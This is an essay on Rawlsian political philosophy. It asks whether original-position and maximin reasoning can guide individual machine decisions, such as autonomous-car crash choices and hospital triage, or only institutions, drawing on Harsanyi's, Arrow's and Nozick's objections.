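# Whether original-position reasoning can guide individual machine decisions or only institutions

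## The original position, maximin and three levels of decision

The original position is a thought experiment about justice. In *A Theory of Justice* (1999, revised from the 1971 edition), John Rawls asked which principles free and equal people would choose together for their society if none of them knew their place in it. He argued that they would first protect equal basic liberties, and then allow economic inequalities only where these also help the people who have least. He offered these principles as an alternative to utilitarianism, the view that a society should maximize total or average well-being.

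Rawls meant the original position for institutions such as constitutions, markets and property law. Some philosophers and engineers have since applied his reasoning to much smaller choices that machines make, such as how a self-driving car should steer when it cannot avoid a collision, or which patient a hospital's triage software should put first. Other philosophers think his arguments do not support this use. The disagreement is hard to follow without some of Rawls's concepts, partly because people use "maximin" for at least two different things and switch between them.

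### The parties and the veil of ignorance

Rawls calls the people who choose in the original position the parties. They are hypothetical, and he stipulates their traits. They are rational in the economist's sense, meaning that they take effective means to their ends. Each tries to do well, with no wish to help or harm the others, and none would accept a loss just so that others have less too. They can also trust one another to keep their agreements. In his later work, Rawls treated them as trustees for the society's citizens, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *John Rawls*.

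The parties choose behind a veil of ignorance. They do not know their class, talents, strength, intelligence or appetite for risk, which generation they belong to, or how rich or developed their society is. They also do not know what they value in life, so Rawls has them choose on the basis of "primary goods", such as rights, opportunities, income and wealth, which are useful for almost any plan of life. The parties assume that they would rather have more of these than less. They do know many general facts, including what economics and psychology can teach about how societies work.

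Rawls asks which set of principles the parties would all accept from a short list (his own two principles, versions of utilitarianism and a few others). Once they have agreed on a set, he imagines them choosing a constitution, and then a legislature making laws, with each step limited by the one before. The parties never decide what should happen to a particular person on a particular day.

The veil is meant to make the agreement fair. Rawls remarks that a man who knew he was rich might propose a principle that counts taxes for welfare as unjust, while one who knew he was poor would probably propose the opposite. Without that knowledge, nobody can tailor a principle to his own case, and nobody can bargain, since nobody knows which terms would favour him. Because the parties are equally ignorant and face the same arguments, Rawls can treat their agreement as the reasoning of one of them picked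 at random. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Original Position* contrasts this with John Locke's social contract, whose parties know everything about themselves. Locke's wealthier men can use that knowledge to extract favourable terms, and the likely result is a state in which a small class of propertied men hold the political rights.

Nobody has ever stood in the original position, and critics, including the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, have objected that a hypothetical agreement binds no one. The usual reply is that the agreement creates no new obligations but is a way of working out what people are already committed to if they accept the conditions of the set-up, such as that wealth should carry no weight in the choice of principles. Rawls accepted an awkward consequence of this. If a slaveholder defends slavery by claiming that he would have agreed to the risk of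 being a slave himself, it is not enough to answer that the slaves never took part in such an agreement. One has to show that the parties in the original position would reject his principle.

### The basic structure and the difference principle

Rawls's principles apply to the basic structure of society, which he defines as "the way in which the major social institutions distribute fundamental rights and duties" and determine how people share the gains of cooperation. By major institutions he means the political constitution and the main economic and social arrangements. His examples are the legal protection of freedom of thought, competitive markets, private property in the means of production, and the monogamous family. He puts the basic structure first because people are born into different positions within it, and these shape their prospects from the start.

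Rawls admitted that the definition is imprecise. On the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's reading, religion falls outside the basic structure, however deeply it affects people's lives, because a society can cooperate without it. By that test, a car maker's software would hardly belong to the basic structure, although traffic law and liability law have a better claim.

Two principles govern this object. The first gives everyone equal basic liberties. The second requires fair equality of opportunity and contains the difference principle, which permits social and economic inequalities only if they work to the greatest expected benefit of the least advantaged. Rawls illustrates this with a society in which people who start out in the entrepreneurial class have better prospects than those who start out as unskilled labourers. The difference principle allows this gap only if closing it would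 leave the labourers even worse off, for example because the entrepreneurs' expected rewards encourage investment that raises wages. Rawls leaves it to economists to determine whether incentives work this way.

Rawls compares representative social positions, such as that of a typical unskilled labourer, by how many primary goods a person who starts in each can expect. If a change leaves the worst-off position exactly as it was, he breaks the tie by comparing the second-worst position, then the third, and so on upwards. Economists and computer scientists call this ordering leximin. Rawls expected the tie-breaker to make little difference in practice, because he thought that in a real economy a large gain for the better off would nearly always leave some way to improve the worst-off position too.

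### The maximin rule

Maximin is a rule in decision theory for a single chooser who does not know which of several circumstances will hold. It makes no reference to classes or labourers. The chooser finds the worst result of each option and takes the option whose worst result is best. Rawls explains the rule with a small table of gains and losses in hundreds of dollars. The version here adds two final columns, which show each option's worst outcome and its average if the three circumstances are treated as equally likely.

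| Option | Circumstance 1 | Circumstance 2 | Circumstance 3 | Worst | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| d1 | −7 | 8 | 12 | −7 | 4.33 |
| d2 | −8 | 7 | 14 | −8 | 4.33 |
| d3 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 5 | 6.33 |

Anyone who follows maximin takes d3, which guarantees a gain of five hundred dollars. Choosing by average gives the same result, since d3 also has the best average. At least some copies of the revised edition print the first figure for d3 as −5, but that must be a misprint, since Rawls's own commentary says the worst d3 can bring is a gain of five hundred dollars. With −5, the average for d3 would fall to 3, and the two methods would seem to disagree.

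Maximin and maximizing expected gain lead to different choices when the first circumstance is unlikely. If it has a 10 per cent chance and the other two have 45 per cent each, the expected gains are $830 for d1, $865 for d2 and $680 for d3. A person who wants the highest expected gain would take d2. If the other two circumstances are equally likely, d2 has a higher expected gain than d3 whenever the chance of the first is below about 21 per cent. A person who follows maximin would still take d3, even if that chance were one in a million, because the rule does not use likelihoods.

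In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975), the economist John Harsanyi criticized maximin for judging each option only by its worst possible outcome. Suppose you live in New York and have two job offers, a dull and badly paid one at home and an excellent one in Chicago that requires you to fly there tomorrow. Because the plane might crash, maximin requires you to stay in New York, however safe the flight and however much you want the other job. Harsanyi added that, by the same reasoning, you could never cross a street.

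Rawls did not dispute this for everyday choices. He gave his own example of the difficulty, in which one option yields either 0 or n and the other yields either 1/n or 1. Maximin favours the second option for every n, even a billion, because 1/n is always more than 0. He called maximin unsuitable as a general guide under uncertainty and defended it only for choices in which likelihoods are unknown, gains above a secure minimum matter little and the alternatives could have intolerable outcomes. He thought the original position meets these conditions to a very high degree.

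### The equal-chance rule

Harsanyi had his own account of what a rational person would do behind a veil. He had set it out in papers of 1953 and 1955, before Rawls published his first version of the original position in 1957, and Rawls credits him for it. The chooser assumes an equal chance of turning out to be each member of society and then maximises expected utility. If a society has n members with levels of well-being u₁, u₂, … , uₙ, each level gets a probability of 1/n, and the value of joining that society is

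(u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ) / n

which is simply its average utility. So the equal-chance rule leads from much the same starting point as Rawls's to average utilitarianism.

The equal-chance rule and maximin can favour different societies. Suppose that in one society of ten people, nine have a well-being of 10 and one has a well-being of 1, while in another all ten have 7. The averages are 9.1 and 7, so the equal-chance rule favours the first society. Maximin favours the second, because its worst-off members have 7 rather than 1.

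Rawls's main objection is to the step where the chances become equal. He describes a newcomer deciding which of several societies to enter. At first the newcomer knows his own abilities and something about each society, so his estimates rest on evidence. Rawls then gradually removes all the evidence, but the newcomer keeps calculating in the same way. The figure 1/n now rests only on the "principle of insufficient reason", which treats possibilities as equally probable when one knows nothing about them. Rawls thought that the parties would refuse to risk their liberties on such a figure, especially since they must justify the result to their descendants. Harsanyi belonged to the Bayesian school, which holds that a rational person maximises expected utility under any uncertainty, and he took the paradoxes of maximin as proof that no other rule was acceptable.

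If the utilities being averaged already reflect strong risk aversion, bad positions count for more. Rawls conceded that with enough risk aversion, the utilitarian answer on economic questions might come very close to the difference principle.

### Why the difference principle is not the maximin rule

The difference principle and the maximin rule for choice under uncertainty both put the worst case first, and economists came to call the difference principle "the maximin criterion". Rawls avoided that name in his book because he did not want one label for two such distinct things. He did use it in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion* (1974), an article for economists, but warned at once that the equity criterion and the rule for choice under uncertainty are "two very different things". He also set out to give reasons for the equity criterion that do not rely on the rule for choice under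 uncertainty.

Only one of the three circumstances in the table will come about, so an option's worst outcome may never happen to anybody. In a society, however, people occupy all the positions at once, and somebody is living in the worst of them. The maximin rule is advice to a chooser about his own risks, whereas the difference principle is a standard for what people who live under common institutions owe one another.

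In the original position, a party who follows maximin must judge every set of institutions as if he were sure to end up at the bottom of it, and so he arrives at the difference principle. Harsanyi took this to be Rawls's argument, which is why he thought the Chicago job example counted against the theory of justice. The example does count against deriving the difference principle from maximin, but it doesn't affect reasons for the principle that don't rely on maximin. To attack the principle itself, Harsanyi needed separate cases, such as a doctor with too little medicine for two patients.

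The word "maximin" has a further use in discussions of machines. An engineer might program a car to pick the manoeuvre that is best for whoever has the lowest chance of survival, and call this maximin. This isn't the rule from decision theory, because it compares several people, not one chooser's possible outcomes. It isn't the difference principle either, because a driver and a cyclist about to collide are not representative social positions, and nobody is estimating what each can expect over a lifetime. The engineer's rule may be a good one, but it needs its own supporting argument.

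### Single decisions, installed rules and the basic structure

Rawls begins his account of the subject of justice by noting that people call many kinds of things just or unjust, including laws, whole social systems, and particular decisions and judgments. For machines, it helps to separate three levels. A single decision is one output in one case involving particular people, as when a car brakes and swerves left at a junction. An installed rule is the decision rule that a developer or regulator puts into many machines, so it applies at thousands of junctions and to people nobody can name in advance. The basic structure is the constitution, laws and economy within which companies build such cars and courts hear injured people's claims.

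A favourable judgment at one level does not settle the others. In his discussion of criminal trials, Rawls notes that a court can follow good rules faithfully and still convict an innocent man through bad luck, with nobody at fault. Conversely, triage software may apply a sensible scoring rule correctly to two patients, one of whom is so ill only because she could never afford a doctor. The fault then lies in the institutions that determined who could see a doctor, and ranking the two patients differently would not repair it.

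Critics charge that small-scale uses of Rawls make a category mistake by applying a principle to a kind of object that its justification does not cover. Rawls's gambling example illustrates the mistake. If people freely make a series of fair bets, the cash each holds at the end is fairly held, whatever the amounts. Someone who handed out the same amounts with no betting could not claim they were fair for that reason, because the bets were what justified them.

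The difference principle would be open to the same misuse if its justification depends on features that only the basic structure has. Rawls's account of the initial situation offers some evidence that it does. He lists the elements of that situation with possible variations on each, and under "subject of justice" he includes the basic structure, the rules of corporate associations and the law of nations, but not single decisions. Only the basic structure belongs to the original position. Choosing either of the other two would create a different choice problem, perhaps with different answers.

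The critics still have to argue for this charge, because Rawls did not rule out applying his principles more widely. He wrote only that there was no reason to suppose in advance that they hold everywhere, and he hoped that a sound theory of the basic structure, suitably modified, would help with the remaining problems of justice. He also said that his theory has two parts, the account of the initial situation and the principles he thought people would choose in it, and that a reader might accept either without the other. Someone can therefore object to programming the difference principle into a car without objecting to asking, from behind a veil of ignorance, how the car should behave.

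## Why Rawls confined the difference principle to the basic structure

Rawls had several reasons for applying the difference principle only to a society's main institutions, and some are stronger than others. Some explain only why he started with institutions. Others, if they are right, mean that the principle would give bad answers, or none, in a single decision about particular people. He did not limit the original position in this way. He also used it to work out what individuals owe one another.

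Rawls's first reason in *A Theory of Justice* is that the basic structure's effects are "so profound and present from the start". Nobody has earned the position they are born into, so merit or desert cannot justify the inequalities that follow from it. Later in the book he contrasts institutions that apply to people from birth, such as the constitution and the basic law of property, with those that people join in pursuit of their own ends. It is much harder to leave the economy than to leave a chess club whose rules one dislikes.

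This is a good reason to deal with the basic structure first, but it doesn't show that a principle suited to the basic structure would be wrong for a chess club. Rawls suggested only that his principles might not work for private associations, might be irrelevant to everyday customs, and might not explain what makes a contract fair. He thought it possible but unlikely that they were perfectly general.

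By 1974 Rawls had become firmer, writing in an article for economists that the maximin criterion (here meaning the difference principle, not the rule for choice under uncertainty) was not meant for small-scale situations, such as how a doctor should treat his patients or a university its students. He called it "a macro not a micro principle". Harsanyi quotes the passage in a postscript to his review. He took it as a reply to his own case of the doctor with too little medicine, and called it inept because he could not see why the number of people should matter to morality.

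Rawls's arguments in *A Theory of Justice* for confining the difference principle to the basic structure mostly depend on considerations other than the number of people affected, such as whether people already have claims on what is being divided and which trade-offs can actually occur. Although the words "macro" and "micro" suggest a distinction based on numbers, that would be a strange basis for a moral boundary.

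### Pure procedural justice and single transactions

Rawls wanted the distribution of income and wealth to work in much the same way as a series of fair bets. If the institutions are just and people keep to the rules, then whatever distribution results, at least within a certain range, is just. He calls the gambling case pure procedural justice because it has no correct result apart from the betting itself. A criminal trial, by contrast, has a correct result but may miss it. Sharing a cake equally also has a correct result, and people can reach it by having whoever cuts the cake take the last piece.

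Rawls thought the difference principle should apply to the rules of an economy because people decide what to do based on what the rules entitle them to, and what they are entitled to depends on what they have done. Suppose Ann takes night shifts because her employer pays extra for them, while Ben, in the same job, prefers to work days. Ann earns 3,000 dollars in a month and Ben earns 2,000. An official who looked only at those sums and wanted to make the smaller one as large as possible would take 500 dollars from Ann and give it to Ben. But Ann worked nights because she was promised the extra pay, and the transfer would break that promise. A tax would not, since Ann can find out the rate before she agrees to the shifts.

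Rawls therefore thought it a mistake to require every change, "considered as a single transaction viewed in isolation", to be just in itself. He also saw a practical advantage in dropping this requirement, since nobody then has to follow the endless changes in particular people's relative positions or find principles complicated enough to deal with them. People who accept his two principles agree to treat much of the information of everyday life as irrelevant to social justice, and anyone with a complaint has to make it from a representative position. This is a serious obstacle to applying the difference principle to a crash, which consists almost entirely of details that Rawls's parties have agreed to ignore, such as how fast a particular cyclist was going and whether she wore a helmet.

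As with the bets, however, the outcome is just only if people actually carry out the procedure, and Rawls held that the required procedure exists only where the basic structure is just. In a society with serious injustices, no one can defend a person's poverty on the grounds that every transaction leading to it followed the rules. It doesn't follow that each doctor or official should apply the difference principle to individual cases. Rawls did allow that officials might sometimes do better to depart from the existing rules to help people whom those rules treat unfairly. He described how far they may go, especially when others have relied on the rules in good faith, as one of the "tangled questions" of political justice.

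### Background justice

Fair dealing between individuals may not be enough to keep a society just, even if it starts out just. Rawls developed this point in his 1978 essay "The Basic Structure as Subject". Many separate agreements, each fair when made, can together produce such large differences in wealth and power that later agreements between the same families or firms are no longer made on fair terms.

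Suppose that fifty families each own a farm of the same size. Some of them sell a field after a bad harvest, always willingly and at the market price. Sixty years later, three families own most of the land, and the other families' grandchildren have to accept whatever work and wages those three offer. Any one sale that was wrong would be hard to identify. A buyer in the first decade could not have known what his purchase would contribute to, so a rule requiring him to find out first would have been useless.

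In *Justice as Fairness*, Rawls (2001) calls what a just basic structure secures "background justice". He says that bargaining advantages inevitably build up over time in any society, which is also a reason for the veil of ignorance. Institutions must correct for these advantages. In the preface to the revised *Theory*, Rawls mentions laws on inheritance and bequest that keep spreading the ownership of capital, and public provision for education and training. In the 1978 essay, he describes the result as a division of labour in which institutions make the adjustments that preserve background justice, while individuals and associations follow simpler rules and can pursue their own aims.

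Unlike the argument from profound effects, this one gives a reason not to ask individuals to follow the difference principle, namely that they are badly placed to do so. Whether the least advantaged class is doing as well as it could over a lifetime depends on wages, taxes, schools and many other things. A doctor with two patients can't see or change these. Even if she always treated the poorer patient first, the prospects of the poor as a class could still get worse.

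Rawls notes a related difficulty with judging the parts of a system separately. An apparent injustice in one institution may make up for an injustice in another, leaving the whole less unjust than it would be with only one of them. A system can also be unjust even though none of its institutions is unjust taken alone, as when one encourages expectations that another ignores.

### Dividing a stock among known people

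Allocative justice concerns how to divide a given collection of goods among definite people whose desires and needs are known. These people did not produce the goods and have no existing cooperative relations with one another. Rawls uses the idea mainly as a contrast with his own conception of justice. Anyone who thinks of social justice as allocation treats the national income as a stock of goods to be divided, and forgets that people produced those goods under rules that gave them claims. Rawls thought utilitarians made this mistake.

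Rawls also says that in a real case of allocation, since nobody has a prior claim to the goods, it is natural to share them out according to desires and needs, or even to aim for the greatest total satisfaction. "Justice becomes a kind of efficiency," he writes, "unless equality is preferred." This is awkward for anyone who cites him in support of maximin for a single decision, because none of the standards he mentions gives absolute priority to whoever is worst off.

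It is less clear how many real cases fit the definition. Two strangers in the path of a car fit it in that they haven't cooperated to produce what is being divided between them, but a chance of survival isn't much like a stock of goods. Patients who have paid taxes or insurance premiums for years may well have prior claims on a hospital. So Rawls's remarks don't amount to a rule for such cases, but they show that he didn't expect his theory of the basic structure to supply one.

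Rawls also warned against judging principles for society by intuitions about individual cases. An official who hands out goods to specific people and a citizen who thinks about the design of society face such different problems that common-sense intuitions about the official's case "may be a poor guide" to the citizen's. This protected his theory from counterexamples about doctors. But if people's convictions about a doctor and two patients are poor evidence about the difference principle as a standard for society, then the principle's success in that role is also poor evidence about what the doctor should do.

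Rawls gives his most specific argument in reply to an objection about extreme trade-offs. Suppose a policy would make the best-off people a billion dollars richer. The difference principle seems to permit it if the prospects of the worst off rise by a penny and to forbid it if they fall by a penny, which looks absurd. Rawls answers that the principle was never intended for such abstract possibilities, because social justice is not a matter of allotting amounts of something at will "among given individuals". In a real society, he says, higher expectations for the better off mostly cover the costs of training or meet the needs of organisation, and so contribute to everyone's advantage. Equal liberties and fair equality of opportunity must also already be in place. As more people get an education and compete for the good positions, large gaps tend to shrink.

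An economist could dispute these predictions, and Rawls himself said that nothing guarantees that the remaining inequalities will be small. But his reply to the objection about the billion and the penny depends on facts about economies that have no counterpart in a single case. A doctor can face a choice between a tiny benefit for the sickest patient and a large one for somebody else, and no competition for educated talent will narrow the difference before she has to decide. Whoever programs the difference principle into triage software therefore needs a different answer to the objection.

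This seems to be the strongest of his reasons, because it explains how the same principle could be acceptable for a society but harsh for a ward without assuming that morality changes with the number of people involved. It is also fairly modest, because it would not count against using the difference principle in a kind of small-scale decision where extreme trade-offs were shown never to arise.

### Local justice

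Many organisations with their own rules fall between the basic structure and a doctor's single choice. In *Justice as Fairness*, Rawls names firms, labour unions, churches, universities and the family. The difference principle does not govern how parents treat their children or divide the family's wealth among them. Universities and churches don't have to organise themselves around equal political liberties.

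Rawls's principles still constrain associations indirectly, through the laws of a just society. A church may excommunicate a heretic but may not burn him, because the law protects liberty of conscience. Universities may not discriminate in certain ways, since that would undermine fair equality of opportunity. Parents may not deprive a child of essential medical care.

The rules that associations should follow within these limits belong to what Rawls calls local justice, a term he takes from the social theorist Jon Elster's book of that name. Rawls distinguishes three levels of justice. Local justice is the innermost, followed by domestic justice, which concerns the basic structure, and then global justice, which concerns relations between peoples. He starts with domestic justice and works both outward and inward from there. He wrote a separate book on relations between peoples but did not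 attempt a systematic account of local justice. He said only that principles for the basic structure limit which local principles are suitable but do not uniquely determine them, because associations have different purposes and special requirements.

On this account, a car maker's policy for its vehicles would fall under local justice because a car maker is a firm, and a hospital's policy for its emergency department presumably would too. A manufacturer could not lawfully build cars that protect only white pedestrians. But Rawls's principles don't determine which policy to adopt among those that respect everyone's basic rights. That choice needs an argument on other grounds, such as what roads and hospitals are for.

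*Justice as Fairness* also gives less support than *A Theory of Justice* for applying Rawls's theory beyond the basic structure. In the earlier book, Rawls hoped to extend his account to other problems of justice and imagined a successor theory, "rightness as fairness", that would use the idea of a contract to choose something like a whole ethical system. In the later book, he presented his theory as a political conception and denied that it was a moral doctrine covering all subjects. He reasoned that citizens of a free society will always hold different religious and philosophical views, so a shared conception of justice cannot depend on any one of them. On that view, it would be odd to consult the theory about every kind of choice, whether a person or a machine makes it.

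Rawls deliberately did not define the boundary of the basic structure sharply, partly because he did not want to prejudge what "more specific or future conditions may call for". A critic who says that some new technology plainly lies outside the basic structure is therefore relying on a boundary that Rawls did not draw.

### Principles for individuals

Although Rawls confines the difference principle to the basic structure, he uses the original position to choose principles for individuals too, since he thinks a complete theory needs them. The parties agree first on principles for the basic structure, then for individuals, then for relations between states, and last on rules for deciding which principle takes priority when two conflict. His general formula is that something is right if it accords with the principles the parties would accept for "things of its kind". This formula covers actions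 as well as constitutions, but it allows different principles for different kinds of things.

Rawls puts principles for individuals after those for institutions because many duties presuppose institutions. A judge's duties, for example, depend on what courts are for. The clearest case is Rawls's principle of fairness, which requires a person to do his part under an institution's rules if the institution is just and he has voluntarily accepted its benefits or used the opportunities it offers. Rawls thought this explains why people must keep promises. Anyone who makes a promise uses a practice that others maintain, and would take advantage of them by breaking his word.

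People have natural duties towards others in general, without having to take them on by a voluntary act. Rawls lists a duty not to injure others, a duty not to cause unnecessary suffering, and a duty of mutual aid, which requires helping someone in need or danger if the risk or loss to the helper is not excessive. He adds a duty of mutual respect, which includes being ready to give people reasons for actions that seriously affect their interests. He regards the duty to support just institutions as the most important natural duty.

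Mutual aid shows how the parties reason about individuals. Following a suggestion of Kant's, Rawls first argues that the duty is in everyone's interest over the long run, because the person who gets help usually gains far more than the helper loses. Suppose that over a lifetime someone expects to need help p times and to give it q times, and that each act of help is worth G to the person who receives it and costs the helper L. The duty pays if

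p × G > q × L

If G is fifty times L, it pays unless he expects to give help more than fifty times as often as he receives it. (Rawls gives no figures. He says only that the chance of needing help should not be much smaller than the chance of having to give it.)

Rawls's calculation in favor of a duty of mutual aid compares likelihoods, so it isn't maximin reasoning, and it fits badly with his claim that the parties have no basis for estimating likelihoods. Every rescue has a rescuer and someone rescued, so the average person gives and receives help about equally often. But a party who treated himself as average would be making something like the equal-chance assumption that Rawls rejects when Harsanyi makes it. Perhaps for this reason, Rawls did not rest the duty mainly on such a calculation. He thought it enough that people who know others will come to their aid live with more trust and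 a stronger sense of their own worth, even if they never need the help.

The duty this reasoning produces isn't a maximin duty either. A passer-by is allowed to abandon a rescue once it becomes too dangerous for him, even though the drowning person is far worse off. The difference principle has no such exemption for the better off.

Rawls did not give individuals the principle of utility either. He imagined a legislator bound by the two principles of justice as an official and by utility as a person. The legislator would have to support both the statute that best fits the two principles and the one that produces the most satisfaction, and these may differ. To avoid such conflicts, the parties need principles for individuals that match those for institutions. Rawls conceded that utility would be compatible with what the parties have already agreed where nobody holds an institutional position,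 and that it might have a place in some limited contexts.

For machines, the difficulty is that duties conflict. A car that can avoid one person only by hitting another can't fulfill its duty not to injure either of them. Rawls found it plausible that duties not to harm outweigh duties to help, where the two are clearly distinct, but that priority doesn't help when every available action harms somebody. He admitted that there are "no obvious rules" for settling conflicts between duties and said he didn't know whether a systematic solution existed. The theory of the basic structure seemed simpler to him, because in a large system of general rules the complications of particular situations tend to cancel out over time. Rawls does derive duties for individuals from the original position, but he doesn't fully rank them, and the hardest crash cases are those that need a ranking.

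### How the veil lifts

A society that has agreed on principles still has to write laws and apply them to people. Rawls describes this as a sequence of four stages. At each stage, the people deciding know whatever they need to answer the question before them, unless that knowledge would bias them. Rawls says the sequence is a way of thinking through different questions of justice, not a description of how real legislatures work.

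Responsibility for road accidents is one example. The parties in the original position choose the two principles of justice without knowing whether their society has any roads.

Then they move to an imagined constitutional convention, where they learn general facts about their society, such as its natural resources, level of economic development and political culture. They still don't know anything about particular individuals, including themselves. Their main standard is the principle of equal basic liberties, and they design a system of government that protects these liberties and is likely to produce just laws.

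The legislature comes after the convention, and its members can draw on the full range of general economic and social facts. A legislator may now know how many people drive, how many die on the roads and what insurance costs, but not whether she owns a car or has to walk to work. The difference principle applies at this stage, as a standard for social and economic policy over the long term. Rawls didn't expect it to settle very much in detail, because applying it precisely takes more information than anyone usually has. Often the most that can be said for a policy is that it isn't clearly unjust. When the principles allow several possible laws, the just one is whichever a legislature has passed under a just constitution.

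In the final stage, judges and administrators apply the rules to particular cases, and citizens follow them. Everyone now has access to all the facts, and Rawls says there is no longer any reason for a veil of ignorance "in any form". A judge hearing an injured pedestrian's claim needs to know how fast the driver was going and who had the right of way. If she put the veil back on, she would lose information the law requires her to use. She still has to be impartial, which means treating similar cases alike under the existing rules and ignoring who is rich or a friend of hers.

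A machine's decision, taken on its own, looks most like the work of this last stage. When a car reacts to two particular people on the road, it has information about them, and Rawls would see no reason in his theory to hide it. He also would not expect a person in the car's place to return to the original position each time, since he says that once a full set of principles is available, people can forget about the original position and apply the principles like any others.

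The table separates the limits that Rawls placed on the veil of ignorance, the difference principle and the maximin rule.

| | Where Rawls uses it | Where he does not use it | His reason for the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veil of ignorance | Choosing principles for institutions, for individuals and for relations between states; in a thinner form, framing a constitution and laws | Applying rules to particular cases | The rules are already settled, and applying them requires the facts of the case |
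| Difference principle | Judging the basic structure by the lifetime prospects of representative positions, mainly through social and economic legislation | The internal rules of associations; sharing out goods among known people; a doctor's treatment of patients | Claims depend on the whole system of rules, and extreme trade-offs that he expects a just economy to exclude can occur in small cases |
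| Maximin rule | Showing why the parties would prefer his two principles to utilitarian ones | Choice under uncertainty in general; his argument for mutual aid | The rule ignores likelihoods, which makes sense only under special conditions |

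## The objection that a moral principle should hold at every scale

Many of Rawls's critics denied that a principle could be right for a society and wrong for a hospital ward, but they drew opposite conclusions. Harsanyi thought the difference principle gives bad answers in small cases, and so must be wrong everywhere. G. A. Cohen, a socialist philosopher, thought it is right for a society, and so must also bind people in their own working lives. Harsanyi's conclusion would rule out using the principle in triage software, while Cohen's might allow it.

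### Harsanyi's two patients

Harsanyi imagined a society of one doctor and two patients, A and B, both critically ill with pneumonia. Only an antibiotic can save them, and the doctor has enough for one. A is otherwise healthy. B has terminal cancer, and the drug would give him a few more months. According to Harsanyi, the difference principle requires the doctor to treat B, who is less fortunate, whereas utilitarianism and common sense favor A, because the drug would do him much more good.

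Harsanyi added a case about education. A society can use its spare resources to teach higher mathematics to someone with an exceptional gift for it, or to train someone with a severe intellectual disability, who would benefit only a little, perhaps by learning to tie his shoelaces. Harsanyi thought that the difference principle again favours the person who gains little, however many gifted students go without a university education as a result.

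The antibiotic case is less clear than Harsanyi made it, because the difference principle compares how people end up under each option, and whichever patient goes without the drug will die. If one counts only the years each still has to live, the worst result is zero either way, so maximin ranks the options equally and leximin breaks the tie in favour of A. Harsanyi's conclusion that the principle favours B can follow if one counts whole lives instead. He gave no ages, but suppose that A is 50 and would live another 40 years with the drug, while B is 30 and would live another six months. The shorter of the two lives is then 30 years if A gets the drug and 30.5 years if B does, so maximin favours B.

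| What one counts | Dose to A | Dose to B | Leximin's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years still to live | A 40, B 0 | A 0, B 0.5 | A |
| Age at death | A 90, B 30 | A 50, B 30.5 | B |

Rawls compares lifetime prospects, so the second row is closer to his theory, and Harsanyi's objection holds for patients like these. But a programmer who wants software to "help the worst off" has to define "worst off", and the definition can reverse the result.

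Rawls defended the difference principle partly by appealing to Kant's idea that people should treat one another as ends and never merely as means. He thought that society treats B as a means if B goes without for the sake of a greater total benefit. Harsanyi replied that refusing somebody a resource he had no prior right to is not using him. If it were, A would have the stronger complaint, since A would lose most of a lifetime so that B could have a few more months.

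Rawls had also warned against relying on counterexamples, because every theory is probably mistaken somewhere and what matters is which comes closest overall. Harsanyi answered that his examples challenged the theory's most basic principle, not a detail. He also thought that the two theories agree about most everyday situations, so only unusual cases can show which is better. That is a sensible way to compare two theories if both claim to cover the unusual cases, but Rawls denied that his did.

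### Scaling the case up

Harsanyi wrote his postscript after Rawls had restricted maximin to large-scale questions. One of its two replies is that his example doesn't depend on scale. A country has to decide whether its scarce doctors and money should go first to the patients who would benefit most or to the most hopelessly ill, and Harsanyi estimated that this choice would affect several hundred thousand people in any major country.

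His other reply is that if large and small situations fall under different principles, there must be some number of people, x, at which the principles change. He asked what moral consideration could determine x.

Rawls's defenders can answer the objection about scale, because he applies his principles according to the kind of institution, whatever its size. Twelve families on an island may have property rules that shape the prospects of every child born there, while the rules of a stamp-collecting society with a million members don't shape anyone's prospects in this way.

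This answer makes Harsanyi's other reply harder to answer. A national health system affects people's prospects from birth, and nobody chooses which one to be born into, so by Rawls's own test it has a good claim to be part of the basic structure. If it is, the difference principle applies to it, and the bad result returns at the level where Rawls said the principle belongs. Rawls had a separate reason for leaving such cases out, because he assumed that everyone's physical needs fall within a normal range. But that assumption excludes the case because it concerns serious illness, regardless of scale, and it would exclude Harsanyi's two patients for the same reason.

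The economist Kenneth Arrow had already described a medical case on the scale of a whole society in *Some Ordinalist-Utilitarian Notes on Rawls's Theory of Justice* (1973). In his example, medical procedures keep some people barely alive, with little satisfaction, but cost so much that everyone else falls into poverty. Maximin apparently requires the procedures as long as the others don't end up worse off than the patients.

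Rawls's answer was that such cases will not occur in practice. Arrow thought this was plainly false, since a government can cut income tax for the rich and welfare payments for the poor at the same time. He added that if everyone's prospects did rise together, maximin and utilitarianism would recommend the same policies, so Rawls's distinctions between them would make no practical difference.

The tax example shows that interests can conflict, but it isn't a counterexample to the difference principle, which forbids the cuts, as many people would want. The medical example is a stronger objection because it prevents Rawls from saying that extreme trade-offs occur only in small cases. He can still say that they are routine on a ward and rare in the design of an economy. That is a reason for more caution about maximin on the ward, but it makes the difference between the two cases one of degree.

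Harsanyi concluded that his criticism, if valid, completely disqualifies Rawls's theory as a competitor to utilitarianism. Yet he recommended maximin as an approximation in economic studies of income distribution and taxation, because it requires less detailed comparisons between different people's satisfactions. If a study based on maximin finds that the top rate of income tax should be 50 per cent, a utilitarian can infer that the best rate is probably a little lower. So Harsanyi was willing to use maximin for the tax system but not for the doctor, which is roughly where Rawls drew the line. His reason was different from Rawls's, because he regarded maximin as a convenient shortcut and insisted that basic principles have to be exactly right.

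An engineer could likewise install maximin as a shortcut without believing that it is the correct principle of justice. She would then have to show that it usually comes close to the best result in the cases her machine will face. Harsanyi's example of the two patients suggests that it may not when one stands to gain 40 years and the other six months.

### Small cases as tests

Robert Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, gave a more general argument for testing principles on small cases. He was a libertarian and did not want to replace Rawls's theory with utilitarianism. He pointed out that people often have little confidence in their judgments about the justice of a whole society, which is too complex to take in at once, but have a much firmer grasp of small situations. Rawls wanted people to adjust their principles and considered judgments until the two fit together, a state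 he called reflective equilibrium. Nozick thought that, for many people, imagining how a principle would work in a small case is an important part of that process.

Rawls doubted that intuitions about distributing goods to particular people were a good guide to designing institutions. Nozick replied that Rawls could not rule out small-scale counterexamples without saying which features of the basic structure, missing from small cases, make special principles appropriate for it.

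Nozick could think of only one such reason. Small cases usually contain entitlements, such as a promised wage or a house that somebody has bought. If a principle is meant to settle which entitlements people should have, it will naturally conflict with some existing ones, and that conflict is not evidence against it. But Nozick doubted that every entitlement comes from institutions, since a person's claim to her own eyes does not seem to. A rule that maximised the position of the worst off might require sighted people to give one or both eyes to blind people. He admitted that such examples sound "slightly hysterical", but added that a society could build the practice into its basic structure, and then nobody could dismiss it as a small case.

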